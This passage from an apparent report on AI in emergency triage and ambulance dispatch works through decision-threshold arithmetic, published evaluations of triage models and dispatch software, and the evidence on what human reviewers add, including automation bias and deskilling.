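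The Swedish survival figures give a rough idea of M. If automatic dispatch raised each patient's chance of survival by 1.5 percentage points, it would save 0.8 of a life among 54 patients, or one life for about 1,900 extra responses. The real gain could be several times larger if these patients otherwise waited a long time. Whether the gain justifies the extra responses depends on what else the ambulances would have been doing.

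Suppose Ruth, the woman with chest pressure, needs an ambulance when most of the county's crews are busy. The crew she would have got may be on its way to a false alarm across town. Let q be the probability that a false alarm delays help for someone and that the delay harms them as much as a missed arrest harms a patient. If such delays are the main harm from false alarms, F equals q × M. Automatic dispatch then does more good than harm only if 54 is greater than 1,519q, which means q must be below about 3.6%.

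Suppose q is 1% on a quiet night and 10% when ambulances are scarce. These values are invented, but a centre could estimate its own from dispatch records. The 1,519 extra responses would help 54 patients in either case, but they would delay about 15 patients on the quiet night and about 152 when ambulances are scarce. The action threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%, while the probability of an arrest in the disputed cases stays at 3.4%. Automatic dispatch by the same software is therefore right only on the quiet night.

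A centre could raise the software's threshold when few ambulances are free, or go back to advisory alerts until crews return. It could also send an ambulance automatically and let a dispatcher recall it after another question or two. A false alarm would then take up two minutes of the crew's time instead of perhaps an hour.

### Adding a trigger or replacing the dispatcher

The gain of 54 arrests depends on letting either the software or the dispatcher trigger a full response. If the software replaced the dispatcher, the centre would miss the arrests that only dispatchers caught. Blomberg and colleagues do not report how many of these there were in the trial, but the software missed about 167 of the 1,110 arrests, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to about 167.

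*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier test of the company's software on recordings of Copenhagen calls from 2014. Of 918 cardiac arrests, the software and the dispatchers both recognised 655, only the software recognised 117, and only the dispatchers recognised 10.

| Who can trigger the response | Arrests recognised | Arrests missed |
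|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher only | 665 (72%) | 253 |
| Software only | 772 (84%) | 146 |
| Either one | 782 (85%) | 136 |

On these figures, relying on the software alone would have missed 10 cardiac arrests that the dispatcher recognized, far fewer than the 117 that the software caught and the dispatcher missed. However, the software judged each recording at the end of the call, and a live system would have to decide sooner.

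Replacing dispatchers with the software looks worse once false alarms are counted. In the later trial, the software recognised about 83 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised about 3,690 more false alarms. Replacement would be justified only if a missed arrest were at least about 44 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio isn't strictly comparable with the ratio of 28, which counts only additional ambulances, because many of the patients behind those false alarms needed an urgent response anyway.

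The software also recognised only cardiac arrest, which accounted for fewer than 1% of the calls, and someone still had to handle the rest. Dispatchers also coach callers through CPR. Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, written by one of the system's developers, reports that an AI coach beat dispatchers in every comparison based on recorded 911 calls. A centre could eventually automate coaching too, but handing over that task would require separate evidence.

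Blomberg and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the software should not dispatch ambulances by itself, noting that almost four in five of its alerts would be false. The trial weakens that objection, since nearly two-thirds of its false alerts were for people who got a full response anyway. The case against replacing the dispatcher is much stronger than the case against automatic dispatch.

### The cost of waiting for a person

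The threshold formula compares acting with doing nothing, but a system can also escalate the case to a person. Let W be the harm caused by waiting for that person when the emergency is real. If the person then decides correctly, the expected harm from escalating is pW. Acting at once is better when p is greater than F/(F + W), which is the original formula with the harm from waiting in place of the harm from a miss.

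Suppose F is 1, M is 50 and W is 5. A system that can only act or do nothing should act when the probability of an emergency is above 2%. If it can also escalate, it should act alone only above about 17%. It should pass less certain cases to a person, unless an emergency is so unlikely that the case isn't worth the person's time. During a surge, when nobody is free for several minutes, W might rise to 25, and the system should act alone above about 4%.

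People also make mistakes after they take over. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who saw a correct alert still failed to recognise 7% of the arrests. Adding 7% of M to the loss from escalating lowers the 17% threshold to about 11%.

For a cardiac arrest, W is large. The chance of survival falls by about 10% for each minute without CPR and defibrillation, according to Byrsell, so even the two-minute queue where San Diego's system puts uncertain callers would be dangerous. In one Swedish study in the thesis, dispatchers took a median of 113 seconds to recognise an arrest, and callers began chest compressions under instruction 240 seconds into the call. The American Heart Association's goals are under 60 seconds for recognition and under 90 seconds for the first compression.

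Automatic dispatch would shorten only part of this delay. Byrsell estimates that sending every ambulance within 60 seconds would have saved 10 more lives, whereas starting instructed compressions within 90 seconds would have saved 73. Software that sends an ambulance without getting anyone to start CPR therefore misses most of the possible benefit.

### One model's mistakes in many places

If a dispatcher struggles with a particular accent, the problem affects only that dispatcher's calls, and someone who rings back may reach a colleague. A model tends to repeat its mistake on every similar call, in every centre that uses it. This also makes a second opinion less useful. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of emergencies together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), while two copies of the same model still miss 20%.

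A dispatcher's errors and a model's aren't fully independent either. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers missed 28% of arrests and the software missed 16%. Both missed the same arrest 136 times, compared with about 40 times if their errors had been unrelated. Combining a person and a model can thus protect patients much less than multiplying the two error rates suggests.

This is probably because both depend on what the caller says. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the arrests that the software missed during the trial period. In 31% of them the caller described an entirely different condition, and in 28% the caller said the patient was breathing normally. People often gasp shortly after their heart stops, and a frightened relative can mistake this for breathing. A dispatcher can ask what the breathing sounds like, whereas the Copenhagen software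 could only analyse the conversation as it happened.

Language barriers were present in 23% of the missed arrests. The threshold formula counts all misses equally, so it rates two models the same if both have an overall sensitivity of 85%, even if one misses 15% of arrests in every group and the other misses 60% among the tenth of callers who speak the language poorly and 10% among the rest. With the second model, families who speak the language poorly face the higher risk each time they call.

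Engineers can correct a mistake in a shared model everywhere at once, but how far this advantage applies depends on the contract. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that Corti is barred from using Seattle's calls to train its models for other customers. That may stop some errors from spreading between cities, but it may also keep Boston, whose ambulance service has used Corti's software to audit its calls, from benefiting from what the company learns in Seattle.

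### When someone else bears the cost

F and M should include the harm to everyone affected. The organisation that sets the threshold bears only some of that harm and may leave out the rest. Health insurers' incentives can be the opposite of a dispatch centre's, because insurers save money when they refuse care.

Seattle's fire department uses Corti's software to direct people away from ambulances. Since December 2023, the software has analysed every medical call to 911 and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a Texas nurse line run by the city's ambulance contractor. The prompts are advisory, and the department says it doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore them. Calls sent to the nurse line rose by 32%, according to the department, which corrected an earlier claim of 50%.

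A correct transfer keeps an ambulance free for someone who needs it more, but most of the harm from a wrong one falls on the patient. The city has exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from its wait-time standards, as Beekman also reported, and it doesn't track how long those patients wait. In 2022, before the live prompts began, a retired woman named Pamela Hogan waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the nurse line. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment, and her estate is suing.

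If a miss is really 50 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily, the software should suggest the nurse line only when the chance of an emergency is below about 2%. If the department overlooks most of the harm from long waits and sets the ratio at 9, the limit rises to 10%, and many more people with real emergencies end up on the nurse line. There is no sign that Seattle set its threshold this way, but it cannot estimate M without records of the waits. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, said in 2025 that the next step was to use the system for more serious calls.

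## Testing the system before it decides

To set a sensible action threshold, an organisation needs error rates that hold for its own callers or patients. It can estimate these from written cases or past records, by running the system silently alongside its staff, by comparing results before and after the system goes live, or by running a randomised trial. The later tests in this list generally cost more and reveal more about what happens to patients. Written cases come first because they can expose a bad system before anyone depends on it, but passing them justifies little more than going on to the next test.

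### Written cases

A vignette is a written case about an invented patient, and physicians agree in advance on how urgent the case is. Researchers can use vignettes to test a system on emergencies that a hospital sees only once a year, and they can change a single detail to see whether the system's answer changes.

The best-known recent test of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, examined ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI tool that advises the public on health, including whether to seek emergency care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Each case came in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses in total. Some versions changed the patient's race or gender, while others added an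 obstacle such as a lack of insurance, or someone who played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health did well in textbook emergencies such as strokes, but overall it under-triaged about 52% of emergencies. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. It also directed users to a suicide crisis line more reliably in lower-risk cases than when they described a specific plan for self-harm. People who use such a tool at home have no nurse to notice these mistakes.

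The 52% figure rests on only four cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 64 responses to those cases, 33 of which under-triaged the patient. Two of the cases describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each condition appears once with measurements and once with symptoms alone. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses, and a physician who reviewed the answers for the study did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately.

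The format of the test also affected the results. The original researchers made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and did not let it ask questions first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave their own asthma case to five other models, 25 times requiring a letter and 25 times letting them answer in their own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but did so all 25 times in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times with letters and 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

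Despite these results, natural conversation did not fix the problem in a second study by the same group, which gave the original 60 cases to six models. Accuracy was 81.8% in the original format. It was 78.7% when the case was in a patient's own words and the model answered in prose, but 84.4% when the model answered the same message with one letter. The table shows how many of 12 responses to each emergency case sent the patient to the emergency department immediately. An AI judge classified the prose answers, and a second judge classified them slightly more generously.

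| Emergency case | Original format | Patient's words, prose answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Averaged over both judges, under-triage was 17% in the original format, 50% in prose and 21% with one letter. The judges had to reduce the advice in each prose answer to a single letter, and the answers that counted as under-triage were mostly less alarming than the label suggests. They generally told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if their blood sugar reading was high or they could not take one.

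Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that a test's format can change the result by more than the choice of model does. They did not show that ChatGPT Health's 52% was wrong, because they did not test ChatGPT Health itself or run the 16 versions of each case. Because format matters this much, a buyer should test a system in the format it will use. Software that dispatches ambulances has to choose a category, so a test that forces a choice is realistic. A chatbot that asks questions needs a test in which a scripted patient answers them, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the most important experiment still missing.

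Newer models do better, at least on a narrower task. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8-MAX. They gave each model the same 50 urological cases three times, in Chinese. Half the cases were emergencies. The models rated urgency correctly in 89% of the 900 responses. Catching every emergency is not enough by itself, because a rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would do that and score only 50%. However, four of the models caught all 25 emergencies in every attempt while sending few or none of the other patients to the emergency department.

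Claude Opus 4.8 missed three emergencies at least once. One patient was a 58-year-old with diabetes, a slight fever, and swelling and numbness between the genitals and the anus. These can be early signs of Fournier's gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue quickly. Claude attributed the numbness partly to the diabetes and suggested an ordinary clinic visit "today or tomorrow".

A correct urgency rating can also come with harmful advice. Another patient had a foreskin trapped behind the head of the penis, which was already losing its blood supply. Kimi 3.0 and DeepSeek V4 correctly sent the patient to the emergency department, but they also explained how to push the foreskin back into place by hand. The two urologists who rated the answers judged this advice unsafe. The urologists found dangerous errors in 28 of the 900 responses (3.1%). An agentic system that can order tests or give instructions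 needs to be scored on all of its actions, not just its urgency rating.

### How many emergencies a test needs

Catching 25 emergencies out of 25 sounds excellent, but a system that misses one emergency in ten would manage it about 7% of the time. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent emergencies is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

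(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 25 emergencies, 3/n is 12%, so the four perfect scores in urology do not rule out a system that misses about one emergency in eight.

An agency that wants to rule out a miss rate above 1% needs to test the system on 300 real emergencies without a miss. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, it needs 3,000. If the system misses one of n emergencies, the agency can rule out only rates above about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 emergencies.

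Only real emergencies count towards n. If one call in 100 to a non-emergency line is a real emergency, a sample of 300 emergencies requires about 30,000 calls. San Diego's line receives that many in 17 to 25 days. Finding out which callers had an emergency is harder. Calculating such a limit from New Orleans's clean audit would require knowing how many of the calls that staff reviewed were real emergencies.

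Repeating a case doesn't add much evidence either. Cai and colleagues collected 75 responses to emergencies from each model, but these concerned only 25 patients, and a model that misunderstands a case once will probably misunderstand it again. Using 75 in the formula would therefore lower the limit to 4% without good reason. The formula is also valid only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet. A model's results on 25 tidy descriptions of urological emergencies are weak evidence of how it would handle a frightened caller with chest pain.

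### Past records

Models tend to do worse on real patients' records, which are messier than written cases. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that GPT-4o's urgency ratings matched the reference answers for 79% of cases from a triage handbook, but for only 57% of 1,000 visits from hospital records. The handbook gives a full account of each patient, whereas the hospital records contain a brief complaint and vital signs, some of them missing. Part of the drop may also come from mistakes by the nurses whose ratings served as reference answers.

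The most widely reported study of records appeared in *Science* in April 2026. The researchers used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They gave the same text to two experienced physicians and to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, at each of three stages (triage, the first examination by a physician, and admission). Two other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had written them, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. At triage, o1-preview gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about 67% of patients (about 51 of 76), compared with 55% (42) and 50% (38) for the two physicians.

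The study is good evidence that AI can diagnose from real records, and current models are much stronger than o1-preview. But it did not test whether AI can decide who should be seen first. The triage nurse doesn't need to know whether the pressure in Ruth's chest comes from a blocked artery or a torn one, because neither can wait. And even if indigestion is the most likely explanation for a patient's pain, sending the patient back to the waiting room may be wrong if there is a 5% chance of a heart attack. Narang makes a similar point in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, saying that emergency physicians mostly have to decide on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next.

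The model also worked from written information that clinicians had already gathered. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang that these models are poor at the rest of the work, such as examining a patient or hearing hesitation in a voice. Rodman would use the technology in an advisory role, to look for diagnostic errors before they cause harm. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes an urgent need for trials that follow patients forward in time. David Reich, a hospital executive in New York who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that the open question is how to introduce such a model in ways that "actually improve care".

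A much larger study did measure triage. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and compared the models' ratings on a five-level scale with those of the physicians on duty. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model, DeepSeek, scored only 0.467 and chose the same level as the physician about 60% of the time. On average, all seven models over-triaged, rating patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

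The models made very different errors when predicting which patients the physicians would admit. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about three-quarters of those patients, while the fast version of GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter. All seven models date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a hospital can't assume one well-known model will behave like another.

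Nedos and colleagues excluded responses that did not fit the required format, for example because the model had invented a clinic name. For DeepSeek, this removed 3,794 patients, or 9.6%. Excluding these responses is reasonable in a study of judgment, but an autonomous system would have had to handle each of those patients. A hospital testing such a system should count an unusable answer as a failure unless the system reliably passes the case to a person.

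Agreement with physicians is also a flawed measure, because a model that disagrees with a physician may be right. Wong and Wong (2026) addressed this in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* by having senior nurses in Hong Kong rate 236 past visits again without seeing the original rating, and by looking up what had happened to 226 of the patients. Of the 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, the AI system had flagged 124 and the nurses at the original triage had flagged 117. Checking outcomes is more useful than measuring agreement alone, because it can reveal errors by both the system and the nurses. However, the study was small and covered a single hospital. Outcomes can also mislead, because an urgent case that staff treated quickly and successfully may later look as if it was never urgent.

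Wong and Wong's system looked up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases before it answered. It over-triaged 30 of the 236 patients, compared with 68 for the same model without this material, while under-triage stayed about the same (3 patients compared with 4). When Lee, Shang and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar past cases, 40 at a time, under-triage fell from 32% to 14% of patients, but over-triage rose from 11% to 18%. A hospital therefore has to test the whole system with the instructions and reference material it will use in practice, because results for the underlying model may not carry over.

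Records also allow a direct test for bias between groups of patients. Lee, Shang and colleagues took 205 real cases, dropped those with too little data, and rewrote each remaining case 12 times, changing only the patient's sex and race. They gave the 2,280 descriptions to seven models, and five rated identical symptoms differently depending on race. In one of the largest gaps, on a scale where 1 is most urgent, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05. Rating minority patients as more urgent runs against the usual pattern in American healthcare, where they tend to get less care. The researchers could not establish the cause.

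OpenAI's o3-mini showed no significant differences between groups, but in the researchers' main test on hospital records it under-triaged 43% of patients, more than any other method tested. A system can treat groups equally and still triage badly, so a hospital needs to test for both. Changing a label in the record also won't reveal every kind of bias, such as when a system misunderstands an accent or underrates pain because some patients describe it in unfamiliar words.

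### Running silently beside staff

In a silent run, the system receives live data and records what it would have decided, but nobody sees the result. The Copenhagen trial did this with the alerts it hid from dispatchers. A silent run can expose practical faults that don't show up in old records, such as a transcript that arrives too late, a blood pressure reading that nobody has entered yet, or a server that can't keep up on a busy evening.

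The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York tested a model that forecasts which emergency patients will need admission. Over two months and nearly 50,000 visits, researchers compared its forecasts with those of more than 500 nurses. The model, trained on more than a million earlier visits, was accurate by itself, and adding the nurses' forecasts did not improve it significantly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*.

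This is strong evidence for using the model to plan beds, but much weaker evidence for using it to decide who can wait, because needing admission is different from needing urgent treatment. A patient with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted but can often wait an hour for a bed. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may go home the same day but could die if not treated within minutes.

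Silent running shows which decisions would have changed, but it often can't show what would have happened as a result. Suppose a nurse sends Ruth straight to a physician, while the silent system rates her as able to wait an hour. If she has a heart attack, the system was clearly wrong. If the physician treats her early and she recovers, nobody can be sure whether waiting an hour would have harmed her.

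Cases where the system and the staff disagree are the most informative. Ideally, independent clinicians should review them without knowing which rating came from the system. They should also check a random sample of the cases where the system and the staff agreed that a patient could wait, because both may have missed the same emergency. Even a thorough review doesn't show how people would react to the system. Callers may hang up when a machine answers, and nurses may examine patients less carefully once they expect software to triage them.

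### Before-and-after comparisons

An organisation can compare the months before a system goes live with the months after. The largest such study of AI-supported triage, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, covered 174,648 visits to three American emergency departments. The software uses information such as age, vital signs and the main complaint to estimate a patient's risk of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or admission. It then suggests one of five urgency levels, with an explanation, and the nurse makes the final choice.

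*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic analysis of the same rollout, compares the 180 days before each hospital adopted the software with the 180 days after. The median stay in the emergency department fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed almost 16 of those 19 minutes to the software. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without adding staff or space.

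The main weakness of this design is that other changes can also affect the results. The rollout ran from May 2021 to April 2023, while the pandemic was still affecting who came to hospital and how many nurses were available. Because the hospitals started on different dates, a single outside event is unlikely to have produced an improvement at each of them just as the software arrived. But a new manager or a redesigned waiting area that came with the software could still have caused an improvement at some hospitals.

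Faster care may also be less safe. After nurses began using the software, they placed 35% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 24%, and many of these patients could go through a fast track. This saved time for everyone if the ratings were right, but the average stay might also have fallen if the software had led nurses to underrate sick patients. A hospital can check for underrating by counting how many fast-track patients later needed intensive care, or came back and died.

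The economic analysis leaves out 3,925 visits in which the patient left before staff decided whether to discharge or admit them. That makes sense for calculating revenue, but a safety evaluation should include these patients, since giving up after a long wait is one of the harms triage is meant to prevent. Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million, which gives a hospital a reason to adopt the software whether or not patients do better. The corresponding author, Scott Levin, works for Danaher, a medical diagnostics company.

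Because nurses could overrule the software, these results apply only to its use as an advisory system.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial deals with the problem of other changes by assigning patients or calls to the new system at random. If the trial is large enough, the groups should be alike in everything else.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial with 18,000 patients at a busy public hospital in Istanbul. Nurses used each of three methods on 6,000 patients: Infermedica, an AI product that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency category, and two standard methods, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the Index and 35 with the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the emergency department were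 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system.

If that were true, it would be one of the largest benefits ever found for a change in triage, but there are strong reasons to doubt it:

- The groups do not look alike. Boğa classified patients by their condition on arrival, using the same definition for all three methods. The Manchester group had 1,198 patients in poor condition and the Infermedica group had 593. Random allocation of 6,000 patients to each group would almost never produce such a gap, and sicker patients die more often however a nurse sorts them.
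- The number of deaths is implausible. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.32 to 0.47, and an interval that narrow implies roughly 500 deaths in the two groups together. The study lasted 23 days and excluded patients who arrived with unstable vital signs.
- The satisfaction scores are oddly uniform. On a 10-point scale, no Infermedica patient gave a score below 8 and no Manchester patient gave one above 8. Surveys of thousands of emergency patients normally include some very unhappy people in every group.
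- The error counts are inflated. Boğa lists 57 triage errors with Infermedica and 162 with the Manchester system, but reviewers read only 300 charts per group. In 300 charts, those rates correspond to about 3 errors and 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

The paper describes the study as both randomised and observational, and the ethics committee's approval is dated seven months after data collection ended. Boğa acknowledges that the study could not firmly establish cause and effect. A hospital should give the study's results very little weight unless an independent trial reproduces them.

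Trials in emergency dispatch are rare. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, of which only two were randomised. Eleven of the others built a model from past data and tested it only on more data from the same source, so their results may not hold elsewhere, for instance in another city.

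None of the 11 checked calibration either, meaning whether about 5% of the calls that a model rates as 5% likely to be an emergency are emergencies. A model can rank calls well and still be badly calibrated. Calibration matters because the action threshold is a probability. If a centre acts on estimates above 2% and the model's estimates are all five times too high, the centre will act on calls with a true probability above 0.4% and send far more ambulances than it intended.

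A system can be more accurate overall than human staff and still under-triage more cases. One model in the review rated 60.8% of cases correctly, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The improvement came mainly from less over-triage (31.1% against 45.7%), while under-triage was slightly higher (8.1% against 6.7%).

In one of the two randomised trials, in Copenhagen, alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. In the other, by Spangler and colleagues, staff had more low-urgency patients waiting than ambulances available and had to choose who got one first. They chose correctly 68.3% of the time with an AI risk score and 62.5% without it. The difference was barely significant (P = .047), and Lee, Kim and Chang rated the trial as having a high risk of bias.

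In both trials, people made the final decision. To test autonomy, researchers would have to let the system's decision take effect in a random half of the cases where it disagrees with staff. These cases can be rare. In more than a year, Copenhagen had only 54 cardiac arrests that the software flagged and the dispatcher missed, so each half would have contained about 27 patients, of whom perhaps three would have survived. A centre with so few patients could not detect an effect on survival, but it could measure how much sooner an ambulance arrives or chest compressions begin, and pool its survival data with other centres running the same trial.

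## Deciding what a human reviewer adds

A human reviewer can catch an AI system's errors but can also overrule its correct decisions, and patients wait during the review. Organisations often say that human review makes an imperfect system acceptable, but they cannot establish this by testing the system alone.

### Approval, veto and audit

| | Approval before action | Chance to veto | Audit afterwards |
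|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The case and the proposed decision | A warning that an action is about to start | The full record, sometimes with the outcome |
| Time available | As long as the patient can wait | A fixed period, often seconds | Days or weeks |
| Errors the reviewer can still prevent | Any error the reviewer notices | Wrong actions, but few failures to act | Only repeats of the error |

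Suppose Ruth calls about chest pressure and the call centre's software rates it as indigestion. If a dispatcher has to approve each rating, they can correct the mistake before it affects her, though every other caller also has to wait for approval. Letting the dispatcher veto the software's actions would probably not help Ruth, because there is no action to veto when the software doesn't send an ambulance. The centre would have to make the software list the callers it decided not to send one to.

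An audit comes too late to help Ruth, but it is the only form of review in which the reviewer may know what was wrong with her. The audit has to include a random sample of cases that seemed to go well, and that sample has to be large if errors are rare.

Reviewers also find it easier to spot a wrong statement than a missing one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on questions that physicians had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A physician reviewing a plan with an omission may find nothing wrong with what the plan includes, and so approve it.

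### How review fails

People often ignore correct advice, as dispatchers did in the Copenhagen trial. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six of these cases. They had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. AI raised their scores, but they left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's own.

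In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both good and bad reliance on AI. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and stayed wrong in the other 61.

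Accepting wrong advice is the opposite failure, known as automation bias. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

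The physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered the share of correct top diagnoses in the affected cases by about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

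Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed supported may have involved harder questions. Explanations don't reliably protect against wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

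A warning about the particular case seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the judgment of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The colours can help only if the other models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

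Both failures can occur on the same ward. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, 27% tended to trust AI alerts too much and 32% tended to resist them. The survey recorded reported attitudes, not behaviour, but the results suggest that telling all staff to trust the system more, or less, would push some of them in the wrong direction.

Review can also become a formality when there are too many decisions to check, a common complaint about health insurers' reviews of denied claims. The evidence in medicine is indirect, because no experiments seem to have varied how many AI decisions each clinician has to check. Careful review can work. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that clinicians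 in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Alister Martin, an emergency physician in Boston, says in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) that when an ambulance crew brings in a patient, there are about three minutes to read the chart before decisions have to start.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who use AI to draft documents reported checking about 70% of the content on average. The survey could not show whether they skipped only the safe passages. Careful checking is harder to sustain when a system is accurate. A reviewer who approves 60 decisions an hour from a system that errs once in 300 will see about one error every five hours, and has to read the other 299 decisions just as carefully to find it.

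Finally, reviewers may lose the skill they need to judge the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths while a physician examines the bowel. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced physicians in Poland, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the study was not randomised, so changes in the mix of patients or the season could explain the fall.

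A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced physicians found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. However, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether the effect exists and how large it is.

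Emergency staff would probably need their skills most when the software fails and every case comes to them at once, a danger that ACEP Now (2024) raised for emergency physicians. Regular shifts without the AI would give staff practice and let their employer measure whether their skills are declining.

### The case for removing the reviewer

Human review harms patients if it delays care, produces no measurable gain and makes an accurate system less accurate. There is some evidence for each part. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), consultations took 10.7% longer when physicians had AI suggestions. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning,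 although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which AI helped physicians, but physicians with AI still did not clearly outperform AI alone. In Wu and colleagues' study, physicians with AI scored below many AI systems working alone, but the scoring rewarded complete plans, and physicians may leave out routine advice that they would give in person.

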